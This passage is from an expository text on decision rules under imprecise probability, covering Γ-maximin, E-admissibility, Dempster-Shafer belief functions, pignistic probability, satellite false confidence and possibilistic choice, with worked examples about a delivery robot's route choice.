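The Hurwicz rule lies between Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax, giving weight *w* to the worst case and 1 − *w* to the best. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, call it Γ-maximix and treat *w* as the agent's degree of ambiguity aversion. The shortcut scores 20*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 60*w*, which is above 40 when *w* is below 2/3. The Hurwicz rule uses only the ends of the range. Ellsberg's rule averages the worst case with the best estimate, so the robot's estimate of 0.8 affects its choice.

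Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility can leave the agent with several permitted options. Under interval dominance, the robot rejects a route only if its highest expected value is below another route's lowest. The shortcut's range of 20 to 80 includes the safe route's 40, so the robot rejects neither. Under maximality, it rejects a route only if another is better under every distribution. The shortcut's advantage over the safe route is 200*p* − 140, which runs from −20 to 40, so both routes remain permitted. Under E-admissibility, a route is permitted if it is best under at least one distribution. Both routes qualify because the safe route is best at *p* = 0.6 and the shortcut is best at *p* = 0.9.

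Interval dominance can keep an option that is clearly worse than another. In one of Troffaes's examples, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 4.10 on heads but loses 0.30 on tails. Their ranges of expected value overlap, so interval dominance permits both. But the first bet is better whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75, which is true throughout the credal set, so maximality excludes the second. Of the six bets that Troffaes compares, interval dominance excludes one, maximality two and E-admissibility three.

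As evidence narrows the credal set, these three rules permit the same options or fewer. If the robot's range shrinks to 0.75–0.9, all three permit only the shortcut. Γ-maximin usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance, when the shortcut's lowest expected value is −100. Whether that is an advantage is disputed, since Levi and Walley thought an agent with little evidence may have no best option.

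Under minimax regret, the robot compares the most it could lose by choosing each route. If the probability of "clear" is 0.6, the shortcut's expected utility is 20 lower than the safe route's. If the probability is 0.9, the safe route's expected utility is 40 lower than the shortcut's. The robot takes the shortcut because 20 is the smaller maximum regret.

This result depends on comparing average payoffs. The robot could instead measure regret after it learns whether the shortcut was clear. Its regret is then 60 if it took the safe route when the shortcut was clear, and 140 if it took the shortcut and found it blocked. The largest expected regret is 0.9 × 60 = 54 for the safe route and 0.4 × 140 = 56 for the shortcut, so the robot narrowly prefers the safe route. A designer who programs an agent to minimize regret therefore has to specify whether regret compares average payoffs or the payoffs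 once the outcome is known.

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. For *n* options, Troffaes counts 2*n* lower or upper expectations for interval dominance and *n*² − *n* for maximality. E-admissibility requires comparing each option with all the others at once. Kikuti and colleagues show that this can be done with one linear program per option, which checks whether any distribution in the set makes that option the best.

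### A third route

Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose the shortcut crosses a drawbridge that is raised to let ships pass, and a ferry runs only while the shortcut is blocked. The ferry route is worth 160 if the shortcut is blocked and 0 if it is clear, so its expected value is 160(1 − *p*).

| Probability of clear | Shortcut | Ferry | Safe route |
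|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 64 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 16 | 40 |

The safe route is maximal because no single alternative is always better. The ferry is worse above 0.75, and the shortcut is worse below 0.7. But the safe route isn't E-admissible, because at every probability in the set either the ferry or the shortcut is better. A Γ-maximin robot would still choose the safe route, since its worst case is 40 and the others' are 20 and 16. Wheeler discusses an example by the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld with the same structure, in which the agent can take a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, or a certain 0.4. If the event's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, Γ-maximin requires taking the certain 0.4, which is the only option that E-admissibility excludes.

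Troffaes sees an advantage for E-admissibility here because a randomized choice can beat an option that is maximal but not E-admissible. If the robot tosses a fair coin between the shortcut and the ferry, its expected value is 30 + 20*p, which runs from 42 to 48 and is better than the safe route at every probability in the set. If the robot can randomize freely, the coin toss counts as another option, so the safe route is no longer maximal, and maximality and E-admissibility agree again. But the robot must then take the route the coin selects, and after the toss a Γ-maximin robot would prefer the safe route to either the shortcut or the ferry.

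The ferry also changes the robot's choice under minimax regret. At 0.6, the best option is now worth 64, so the shortcut's largest regret rises from 20 to 44. The safe route's largest regret stays at 40, so the robot switches from the shortcut to the safe route, even though it doesn't take the ferry. This dependence on unchosen options is a serious drawback in an agent whose options change often. Γ-maximin and the Hurwicz rule avoid it because each option's score depends only on its own payoffs.

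### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Savage showed which preferences amount to maximizing expected utility with one probability distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, did the same for Γ-maximin. In their framework an agent can mix two acts in known proportions. A half-and-half mixture gives it, in every state, an even chance of the payoff from each act. They use six axioms:

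- *Weak order:* the agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
- *Certainty independence:* if it prefers *f* to *g*, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same result in every state.
- *Continuity:* if it prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g* and another is worse.
- *Monotonicity:* if the result of *f* is at least as good as that of *g* in every state, the agent likes *f* at least as much.
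- *Uncertainty aversion:* if it is indifferent between *f* and *g*, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.
- *Non-degeneracy:* it isn't indifferent between all acts.

An agent satisfies the first five axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probability distributions, it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The sixth axiom makes the set unique.

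The uncertainty aversion axiom formalizes aversion to ambiguity. In Kosoy's version of Ellsberg's urn, bets on red and black are each worth $40 to the agent, but a half-and-half mixture of the two is worth $50 because it hedges against the urn's unknown contents. A precise Bayesian also satisfies the axiom, but only because it values any mixture of two equally good acts the same as either act.

The standard independence axiom would rule out valuing hedges, because it applies to mixtures with any act. Certainty independence applies only to mixtures with an act whose result is the same in every state. A Γ-maximin robot choosing among the three routes prefers the safe route to the shortcut. Mixing each of these two equally with a certain 60 preserves the order, with worst cases of 50 for the safe route and 40 for the shortcut. Mixing each equally with the ferry reverses the order, with worst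 cases of 28 for the safe route and 42 for the shortcut. The ferry does well when the shortcut does badly, so it hedges the shortcut in a way that a certain 60 cannot.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the set can represent either the beliefs of an agent with too little information to form one prior or the possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case the theorem supports Wald's minimax rule. In the first reading, the set is derived from the agent's preferences rather than from its evidence, so a wide set may reflect a strong dislike of ambiguity as well as a lack of data.

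Levi and Walley would reject the first axiom, since they allow an agent to leave some options unranked. Kikuti and colleagues describe an agent that drops completeness but keeps independence, and so prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. Two agents with the same credal set can therefore depart from Savage in different ways. One ranks every option but values hedges, while the other satisfies independence but leaves some pairs unranked.

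### Are the ends of the range arbitrary?

If the robot has no good reason to assign a probability of 0.8 rather than 0.79, a critic can also ask why its range starts at 0.6 rather than 0.59, since the range replaces one exact number with two. A set of possible ranges would need exact limits too, and so on without end. Williamson concludes that it is best to stop at a single probability.

Walley replies that a credal set usually describes an agent's beliefs incompletely. A lower probability of 0.6 means that the robot is willing to pay 0.60 for the ticket on "clear", not that it has considered 0.61 and refused. The robot can safely round this figure down and lose only some precision. A point estimate has no safe direction for rounding, because rounding in either direction makes one side of the bet look too good.

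The ends of an interval may also follow from other judgments. In the example of the bridge and the tunnel, the limits of 0.6 and 0.8 are as well supported as the two records the robot used to calculate them. Wheeler adds that an agent doesn't have to think of every distribution in its credal set. It can start with a few judgments, such as "this is more likely than not" or "the odds against that are at least three to one", and work out the set they imply.

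A third, practical defense is that a model needs only the detail that matters for its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to calculating the tides, which requires including the moon but not Venus. Similarly, an agent may need a range to represent suspended judgment, but not a range of ranges. A probability distribution over the range wouldn't represent suspended judgment if the agent then averaged over it. Equal weights on 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.75, and the robot would act like any other precise Bayesian with that estimate.

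These replies explain why a range can be better supported than a point, but they don't make the robot's choice less sensitive to its inputs. A precise Bayesian robot with the estimate 0.8 changes routes if the estimate falls by more than 0.1, and a Γ-maximin robot with the range 0.6–0.9 changes routes if the lower end rises by more than 0.1. Each robot's choice depends on whether its estimate or lower end is above 0.7, and setting that input carelessly does as much harm in either case.

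Forecasters that report ranges are also harder to train and test. Under a *strictly proper* scoring rule, such as the logarithmic rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually believes. Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Jay Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule with ordinary numerical scores can be strictly proper for imprecise probabilities, so a designer cannot rely on such a rule to make an honest range the one best report.

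## Belief functions

Ellsberg's second urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A *belief function* can represent exactly this knowledge by giving one third of the agent's support to "red" and two thirds to "black or yellow", without dividing the two thirds between black and yellow. The statistician Arthur Dempster published the mathematics in 1967, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book, so researchers call it Dempster–Shafer theory.

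### Mass, belief and plausibility

An agent that uses the theory lists the possible outcomes, exactly one of which is true, and spreads a total *mass* of 1 over sets of them. Mass on a set supports the claim that the truth is somewhere in that set, and nothing more specific. The agent's *belief* in a claim A is the total mass on sets that guarantee it. The claim's *plausibility* is the total mass on sets that don't rule it out:

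Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B that lies inside A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A = 1 − Bel(not A)

In the urn, "black" and "yellow" each have belief 0 and plausibility 2/3, but "black or yellow" has belief 2/3. Beliefs therefore don't add up as probabilities do.

The delivery robot has a mass of 0.6 on "clear", 0.1 on "blocked" and 0.3 on "clear or blocked". Its belief in "clear" is 0.6, and the plausibility of "clear" is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. With no evidence, the robot would put its whole mass on "clear or blocked", and each outcome would have belief 0 and plausibility 1. If all its mass were on single outcomes, belief and plausibility would both equal an ordinary probability.

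### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines masses from independent sources. Suppose a dispatcher tells a robot that the shortcut is clear. There is a 2/3 chance that the dispatcher has current information, and otherwise the report is uninformative. A driver reports that the shortcut is blocked, but there is a 1/4 chance that the driver looked at the right road. For each combination of reliable and unreliable reports, the robot multiplies the chances and assigns the product to the set of possibilities consistent with the reliable reports.

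| | Driver informed (1/4) | Driver uninformed (3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher informed (2/3) | 1/6, contradiction | 1/2 on "clear" |
| Dispatcher uninformed (1/3) | 1/12 on "blocked" | 1/4 on "clear or blocked" |

The dispatcher and the driver can't both be right, so the robot discards the 1/6. It then divides the other products by 5/6 so they add up to 1, which gives masses of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

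The rule relies heavily on the sources being independent. If a second dispatcher only repeats what the first one said, and the robot treats the repetition as new evidence, its mass on "clear" rises from 2/3 to 8/9 before it hears from the driver.

A belief function also defines a credal set, which contains every distribution the agent can reach by dividing each mass among the outcomes in its set. For the robot, this is again every probability of "clear" from 0.6 to 0.9. But Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, warn that interpreting a belief function as a credal set is incompatible with Dempster's rule. If the two reports were limits on a single unknown probability, the probability of "clear" would be between 2/3 and 3/4, a much narrower range than the 0.6 to 0.9 that Dempster's rule gives. A designer therefore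 has to decide what the numbers mean before adding a second source.

### Zadeh's two doctors

In 1984 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, criticized Dempster's rule with an example about two doctors. The first gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and a 0.01 probability of a brain tumor. The second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis they share, and the product of its two probabilities is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as contradictory and scales the 0.0001 up to 1, so the tumor becomes certain. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out that the doctors' exact numbers make no difference; the tumor would be certain even if each doctor gave it one chance in a million.

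R. Haenni replied in 2005 that the fault lies in how Zadeh modeled the situation, an argument that R Project's *Zadeh Example* develops. Zadeh's numbers mean that the first doctor rules out concussion and the second rules out meningitis, so if both are right about that, only the tumor is left. A Bayesian who gave the three diagnoses equal prior probabilities and treated the opinions as independent evidence would reach the same answer by multiplying the same numbers. R Project's version assumes only that at least one doctor has the right diagnosis. It gives a mass of 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion", and the plausibility of a tumor falls to 0.02. *DSmT*, written by supporters of a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a different problem from Zadeh's.

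Another reply is to treat the doctors as fallible. If each has a 10 percent chance of knowing nothing useful, Dempster's rule assigns a belief of 0.47 to meningitis, 0.47 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumor. This small doubt removes the absurd result, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects the approach as a general solution because an agent may not know how reliable its sources are.

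Other researchers changed the rule. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several alternatives on a milder version of the example. Philippe Smets left the conflicting mass on the empty set, which allows that none of the listed diagnoses may be right. Ronald Yager moved it to "any of the three". Didier Dubois and Henri Prade moved each conflicting product to "one or the other". In the doctors' example, this gives the same masses as R Project's version.

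Zadeh thought that some evidence shouldn't be combined at all. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013), which dates from 1986, proposes a test that uses a table of cases with one column for each source. The sources are combinable only if someone could fill in both columns in the stated proportions without a contradiction in any row. The doctors fail because they would contradict each other in at least 99 of every 100 rows. The dispatcher and the driver pass because 2/3 and 1/4 add up to less than 1.

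### Choosing with a belief function

Shafer's book contained no rule for making decisions. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews the rules that researchers have proposed since. The most cautious one assumes the worst outcome in each set and weights it by the set's mass. For the shortcut this gives

0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−100) = 20.

Assuming the best outcome in each set gives 80. These are the lower and upper expectations from the credal set, so a robot that maximizes the lower expectation again takes the safe route.

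An agent can also apply the Hurwicz rule to these two expectations. *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (Strat, 2013) interprets the rule's weight as a probability, using the example of a carnival wheel with ten equal sectors. Four sectors pay $1, two pay $5, two pay $10, one pays $20, and the last is covered but must show one of the same amounts. The average prize is $5.50 if the covered sector shows $1 and $7.40 if it shows $20. Let *r* be the probability that the covered sector shows what the player would have chosen, rather than what the owner would have chosen. A spin is then worth 5.50 + 1.90*r* dollars, so a player should pay $6 only if *r* is above about 0.26. Strat suggests setting *r* to zero here because the owner covered the sector.

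Jean-Yves Jaffray provided axioms for a more general version of this rule, in which the weight can vary with the best and worst outcomes of a set. One of the axioms is that only those two outcomes matter when comparing sets. Ma and colleagues instead set the weight on the worst case according to how much mass the agent leaves uncommitted, so the agent is more cautious when it has less evidence. This property is appealing, but Denœux finds little justification for the formula.

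Other rules leave some options unranked. Denœux compares these rules using four stocks whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. The investor assigns a mass of 0.4 to scenario 1, 0.2 to "1 or 2", 0.1 to scenario 3 and 0.3 to "any of the three".

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 25 | 23 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
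| B | 49 | 70 | 2 | 30.2 | 54.8 |
| C | 4 | 96 | 1 | 2.8 | 49.7 |
| D | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22.3 | 49.3 |

Interval dominance rejects nothing, because all four ranges overlap. *Interval bound dominance* prefers one stock to another if its lower and upper expectations are both higher, which is equivalent to preferring it under every Hurwicz weight. This leaves only B. Maximality and E-admissibility also keep A, because A is worth 31.4 and B only 30.2 if all the uncommitted 0.3 belongs to scenario 3 and the 0.2 belongs to scenario 1. An agent that compares only the ends of the ranges can therefore reject an option that is best under one of its own admissible distributions. In the shortcut example, all four rules permit both routes.

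Shafer's proposal, written in 1982 but unpublished until 2016, replaces utilities with goals. He doubted that people have ready-made utilities that can be measured. To say how much a new car is worth to you, for example, you would need to judge how likely you are to lose your license. Goals are easier to state because people adopt them deliberately. Each goal has a weight, and an act's score on that goal is the weight multiplied by the difference between two beliefs, the belief that the act achieves the goal minus the belief that it rules the goal out.

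Suppose the robot has two goals, "arrive undamaged" with weight 140 and "arrive early" with weight 60. The shortcut achieves both if it is clear and neither if it is blocked, so it scores (0.6 − 0.1) × 200 = 100. The safe route is certain to achieve the first goal and miss the second, so it scores 140 − 60 = 80, and the robot takes the shortcut. With these goals, the method ranks the routes as the Hurwicz rule does with equal weight on the best and worst cases, so it is less cautious than maximizing the lower expectation.

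### Smets's betting probabilities

Smets thought that an agent should hold its beliefs in one form and bet in another. In Smets (2013), *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty*, a paper first published in 1990, he separates a *credal* level, where the agent keeps its belief function and updates it, from a *pignistic* level, where it makes decisions. (*Pignus* is Latin for a bet.) To decide, the agent divides each mass equally among the outcomes in its set:

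BetP(*x*) = sum of m(A)/|A| over every set A that contains *x*,

where |A| is the number of outcomes in A. The robot splits its uncommitted 0.3 equally, so the pignistic probability of "clear" is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The shortcut is then worth 200 × 0.75 − 100 = 50, and the robot takes it.

Smets accepted the Bayesian argument that coherent bets require a probability function. The robot would pay $75 for a $100 ticket on "clear" and $25 for one on "blocked". These prices add up to $100, so the robot is safe from a Dutch book. Its beliefs of 0.6 and 0.1 don't add up to 1, but it never uses them as prices. In Smets's view, the Dutch book argument applies to how an agent bets, not to how it represents its evidence.

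Many other ways of dividing the mass would produce a probability function. Smets derived the equal split from further conditions. Renaming the outcomes must not change the result, impossible outcomes must get zero probability, and beliefs that are already probabilities must stay as they are. Finally, if a coin toss decides which of two belief functions applies, the agent must get the same betting probabilities whether it mixes the belief functions and then converts the mixture, or converts each one and then mixes the results. Denœux thinks Smets's argument for this last condition needs another look. He also notes that Snow disputed in 1998 whether the method avoids Dutch books, and that Smets's reply was never published.

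A more practical problem is that the result depends on how the designer lists the outcomes. If the list separates "blocked by a landslide" from "blocked by traffic", the robot divides the 0.3 three ways, the probability of "clear" falls to 0.7, and the two routes are equally good. With a third cause of blockage on the list, the probability falls to 0.675, the shortcut is worth 35, and the robot takes the safe route, although nothing about the road has changed. If the robot switched from the first list to the second between bets, it could buy a ticket on "clear" for $75 and sell it back for $70, so the protection against Dutch books holds only while the list stays fixed. Smets answered that the agent must first choose a "betting frame", but Denœux observes that the right choice is often unclear.

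The equal split also removes the aversion to ambiguity that Ellsberg described. Each color in his second urn gets a pignistic probability of one third, so the agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. An agent that has the same belief function but maximizes its lower expectation makes the ambiguity-averse choices.

### Satellites and false confidence

The strongest recent criticism of ordinary probability from this field concerns satellites. Operators estimate how closely two satellites will pass and move one if a collision is too likely. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examine the usual calculation, which places a normal distribution around the estimated position. A collision happens if the distance between the satellites is less than their combined radius, *R*. Let *S* be the standard deviation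 of the error in each direction. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed probability of a collision is only

1 − exp(−*R*²/2*S*²).

| Error relative to size (*S*/*R*) | Highest possible collision probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.12% |

Poorer tracking data spread the probability over a larger area, so less of it falls in the small circle where the satellites collide. When the error is ten times the satellites' combined radius, an operator will always compute at least a 99.5 percent probability of safety, even if the satellites are about to hit each other. Errors that large are normal, because tracking is often off by hundreds of meters and satellites are only meters across.

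Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. A NASA group treats any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold detects 91 percent of impending head-on collisions when *S*/*R* is 10, 65 percent when it is 20, and none when it is above about 34.

Their false confidence theorem generalizes the point. It applies when an agent's probabilities for an unknown quantity form a continuous distribution with a bounded density, as most Bayesian posteriors do. For any level of confidence and any frequency below 100 percent, some false claim will receive at least that much confidence at least that often when the agent draws new data. The proof uses an interval around the true value so small that the agent almost always gives it very little probability. Because probabilities add up to 1, the agent must give the rest to the false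 claim that the value lies outside the interval.

The false confidence theorem proves only that affected claims exist, as Martin (2024) stresses in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, so a designer has to check whether they matter in a given application. An agent loses little by believing that a quantity isn't within a millionth of its true value. Affected claims do matter for satellites, because "no collision" covers all but a small region of possibilities.

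The theorem also concerns what an agent would conclude from many sets of data when the truth is fixed. A Bayesian usually wants to know how often collisions happen among all encounters with a computed risk of 0.5 percent. If the prior matches the real frequencies, the answer is one in 200, and the low figure is correct. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) accepts that there is no false confidence when the prior probabilities are real. Balch and colleagues' conclusion that on this question "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong" is therefore too broad. Their example is evidence against treating a convenient prior as neutral. A flat prior over positions strongly favors large distances, since there is far more space away from a satellite than near it.

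Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, show that the problem can be avoided for the collision question by using a probability distribution built directly for the distance between the satellites. They calibrate it so that its intervals contain the true distance at the stated rate. In one of their examples, the satellites have a combined radius of 2 and a true distance of 1.99, so they barely collide, but noisy data put the distance at 5. A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior gives a collision probability of about 5 percent, while the calibrated distribution gives 22 percent. They add that experienced operators already use the computed probability to flag dangerous encounters, not to guarantee safety. A precise Bayesian could also decide that a 0.5 percent chance of losing a satellite justifies moving it or paying for better tracking.

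Balch and colleagues propose a simple belief function as a remedy. The operator draws a region around each satellite's estimated position that will contain the true position 99.9 percent of the time, assigns a mass of 0.999 to that region and leaves the remaining 0.001 uncommitted. If the operator moves a satellite whenever the two regions come close enough for a collision, collisions will occur in at most about 0.2 percent of encounters. Poor data now make the regions larger and the operator more cautious, which leads to more unnecessary maneuvers unless better data arrive in time.

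This guarantee comes from how often the regions contain the truth. The robot's masses of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 don't have this guarantee, and a belief function that differs only slightly from a probability can be almost as misleading as one. An agent can also lose the protection by converting its belief function into pignistic probabilities before it acts. If the operator spread each region's mass evenly over the region, poor data would again make a collision look unlikely.

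## Possibility theory

Suppose the delivery robot assigns a mass of 0.6 to "clear" and the remaining 0.4 to "clear or blocked". The first set lies inside the second. When a belief function's sets are nested like this, an agent can replace the function with a single grade for each outcome, and these grades form a *possibility distribution*. Lotfi Zadeh proposed possibility theory in 1978, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade later developed much of the theory, including its decision rules.

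### Possibility and necessity

A possibility distribution π grades every outcome from 0 to 1, and at least one outcome must have the grade 1. A grade of 0 means that the agent rules the outcome out, and a grade of 1 means that nothing it knows counts against it. Two measures then apply to any claim A:

Π(A) = the largest π(*s*) among the outcomes *s* that make A true

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

The *possibility* Π(A) is the degree to which A fits what the agent knows, and the *necessity* N(A) is the degree to which its knowledge implies A. If the robot gives "clear" a possibility of 1 and "blocked" a possibility of 0.4, the necessity of "clear" is 0.6 and the necessity of "blocked" is 0.

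Probabilities are added because they divide a fixed total among the outcomes. Possibility measures how far the agent is from ruling something out, and an agent can rule out a group of outcomes only by ruling out all of them. A group therefore has the same possibility as its most possible member. If the robot's designer splits "blocked" into "blocked by a landslide" and "blocked by traffic", each with possibility 0.4, "blocked" still has possibility 0.4. Smets's betting probabilities change under such a split. Total ignorance is also easy to represent, since every outcome gets possibility 1 however many there are.

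Lawry, Crosscombe and Harvey (2020), in *Distributed Possibilistic Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that necessity and possibility can serve as lower and upper probabilities. On that reading, the robot's probability of "clear" lies between 0.6 and 1. No possibility distribution could match the narrower range of 0.6 to 0.9 in earlier sections, because some outcome must have possibility 1, and so any claim with necessity above 0 must also have possibility 1. The robot's earlier belief function put a mass of 0.1 on "blocked", and a possibility distribution cannot represent that evidence alongside the stronger evidence for "clear".

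Lawry and colleagues also give a rule for merging two agents' distributions. In its simplest form, the agents keep the lower of their two grades for each outcome, then raise all the results by the same amount until the highest is 1. The more they disagree, the larger the increase and the greater their shared ignorance. If each of Zadeh's two doctors gives a possibility of 1 to a favored diagnosis, 0.01 to a tumor and 0 to the other doctor's favored diagnosis, the merged grades are 1 for the tumor and 0.99 for each of the others. The necessity of a tumor is then only 0.01, whereas Dempster's rule makes a tumor certain.

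### Numbers or only an order

In the *numerical* version of the theory, the sizes of the grades matter and the agent can multiply them. *Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Thomas and Houssineau, 2024) uses a form of Bayes' rule that multiplies each hypothesis's possibility by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. It then divides the products by the largest one, instead of by their sum, so that the top grade is again 1.

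Suppose the robot has seen the shortcut clear on three days out of four and starts with a possibility of 1 for every value of *p*, the chance of "clear". The possibility of *p* is then *p*³(1 − *p*) divided by its maximum, which occurs at *p* = 0.75. A chance of 0.6 still has a possibility of 0.82, but this falls to 0.007 after 75 clear days in 100. The necessity that *p* is above the break-even point of 0.7 is 0.02 after four days and 0.46 after 100. Three Bayesians with different priors disagreed about the route after four days. This robot needs no prior opinion, but after the same four days it has almost no support for preferring either route. It must still choose one, and the possibility and necessity values alone don't determine which.

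In the *qualitative* version, only the order of the grades matters, so they could be words such as "impossible", "surprising" and "normal". An agent can compare such grades and reverse their order, but it can't add or multiply them, so it can't calculate an expected value.

### Optimistic and pessimistic choice

Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, a paper from 1998, set out two rules for choosing with such grades. Let μ(*s*) be the grade of the result that an option gives in state *s*, on the same scale as the possibilities. The option's scores are

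pessimistic = the minimum over *s* of max(1 − π(*s*), μ(*s*))

optimistic = the maximum over *s* of min(π(*s*), μ(*s*)).

A pessimistic agent gives an option a high score only if the result is good in every state that is fairly possible. An optimistic agent gives it a high score if the result is good in at least one such state. If every state has possibility 1, the pessimistic score is the option's worst result and the optimistic score is its best. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* therefore describes the pessimistic rule as a weighted form of Wald's worst-case rule.

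In the shortcut example, grade the outcomes 100, 40 and −100 as 1, 0.7 and 0. The pessimistic scores are:

- shortcut: min(max(0, 1), max(0.6, 0)) = 0.6
- safe route: min(max(0, 0.7), max(0.6, 0.7)) = 0.7

The pessimistic robot takes the safe route. Under the optimistic rule, the shortcut scores max(min(1, 1), min(0.4, 0)) = 1 and the safe route again scores 0.7, so the optimistic robot takes the shortcut.

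The pessimistic robot compares 0.6, its certainty that the shortcut is clear, with 0.7, the value of the safe route. It would switch to the shortcut if the possibility of "blocked" fell below 0.3. The designer must judge whether that degree of certainty ranks above or below that value, but doesn't need exact numbers. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that putting certainty and value on one scale is a strong assumption, but they report that methods without it are either indecisive or very risky.

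When an option has two possible results, both rules score it by taking the middle one of three grades, which are the better result, the worse result and the agent's confidence in getting the better one. For the pessimistic robot these are 1, 0 and 0.6, so the score is 0.6. Dubois and colleagues use a lottery to show how this differs from averaging. The prize changes from a trip to the seaside to a less attractive trip to the mountains. An agent that maximizes expected utility values the new ticket below both the old ticket and a guaranteed trip to the mountains. An agent that uses a qualitative rule values the new ticket the same as the old one if winning isn't plausible enough, and otherwise the same as the guaranteed trip. Dubois and colleagues argue that qualitative rules suit decisions made only once, since averaging treats a decision as if the agent faced it repeatedly. A Bayesian would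 reject that description of averaging, because Savage's axioms concern single choices too.

The axioms for the two rules keep Savage's requirement that the agent can rank any two acts, but they drop the sure-thing principle. One further axiom expresses the agent's pessimism or optimism. Under the pessimist's axiom, if an agent starting from a certain −100 sees an improvement in getting 100 when the shortcut is clear, it must see no improvement in getting 100 only when the shortcut is blocked. The pessimistic robot scores these changes 0.6 and 0. Under the optimist's axiom, if an agent starting from a certain 100 minds getting −100 when the shortcut is clear, it must not mind getting −100 only when the shortcut is blocked. A precise Bayesian that gives both states a positive probability violates both axioms.

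Giang and Shenoy object to this way of representing attitudes in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (2013). In expected utility theory, a person's utility function represents their risk aversion, and the same axioms cover cautious and bold people. Under the approach they criticize, a person must choose between two sets of axioms and may not know which fits. Their alternative gives each option two grades, one for how possible it makes the best outcome and one for the worst.

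### Why so many options tie

The pessimistic rule can ignore very large differences between options. *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2013) points out that the rule ranks a sure loss of $1,000 no lower than a gamble in which losing $1,000 and gaining $1,000,000 are equally possible. Both options have the same worst fully possible result, and nothing else affects the score.

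Suppose a second shortcut is worth 100 if clear and −50 if blocked, with −50 graded 0.25. It is never worse than the first shortcut and is better if blocked, but both have a pessimistic score of 0.6, because max(0.6, 0.25) and max(0.6, 0) are both 0.6. A robot that breaks ties at random may therefore take the worse shortcut. A Γ-maximin robot that requires the probability of "clear" to be at least 0.6 would prefer the second shortcut, because its lower expectation is 40, compared with 20 for the first.

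Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2018), in *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes*, call this the *drowning effect*. With five outcomes and eleven grades, there are 11⁵ − 10⁵ = 61,051 possibility distributions, but the pessimistic rule can give them at most eleven scores, so ties must be common. Weng (2012), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, shows that Giang and Shenoy's pairs raise the number of scores only to 21, and that the distributions are concentrated in a few of these levels.

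The optimistic score can break some ties in the pessimistic score, but not the tie between the two shortcuts, which both have an optimistic score of 1. Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, replace the minimum and maximum with *lexicographic* comparisons, in which the agent first compares the grades that decide the score and, if they are equal, compares the next ones. In the blocked state, the first shortcut has grades of 0.6 and 0, and the second has grades of 0.6 and 0.25. The agent therefore compares 0 with 0.25 and takes the second shortcut.

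Fargier and Sabbadin also found that these refined rules are special cases of expected utility. The agent chooses as if it had numerical probabilities and utilities spaced so far apart that a higher grade always outweighs any combination of lower ones. The agent still needs only an ordering as input. But if a designer adopted possibility theory to avoid precise probabilities and then used these rules to break ties, a Bayesian with precise probabilities could make the same choices as the resulting agent.

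Some ties arise only in sequences of decisions. Weng compares a 0.1 possibility of the worst outcome with a 0.1 possibility of reaching a second gamble, in which the best outcome is fully possible and the worst has possibility 0.5. The second prospect leaves more room for recovery, but the usual calculation treats them as equal because min(0.1, 0.5) is 0.1. Weng resolves this by keeping the whole list of grades along each path. Ben Amor and colleagues similarly compare complete plans by their full sets of paths and give algorithms that find the best plan by working backward from the end.

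### Planning with possibilities

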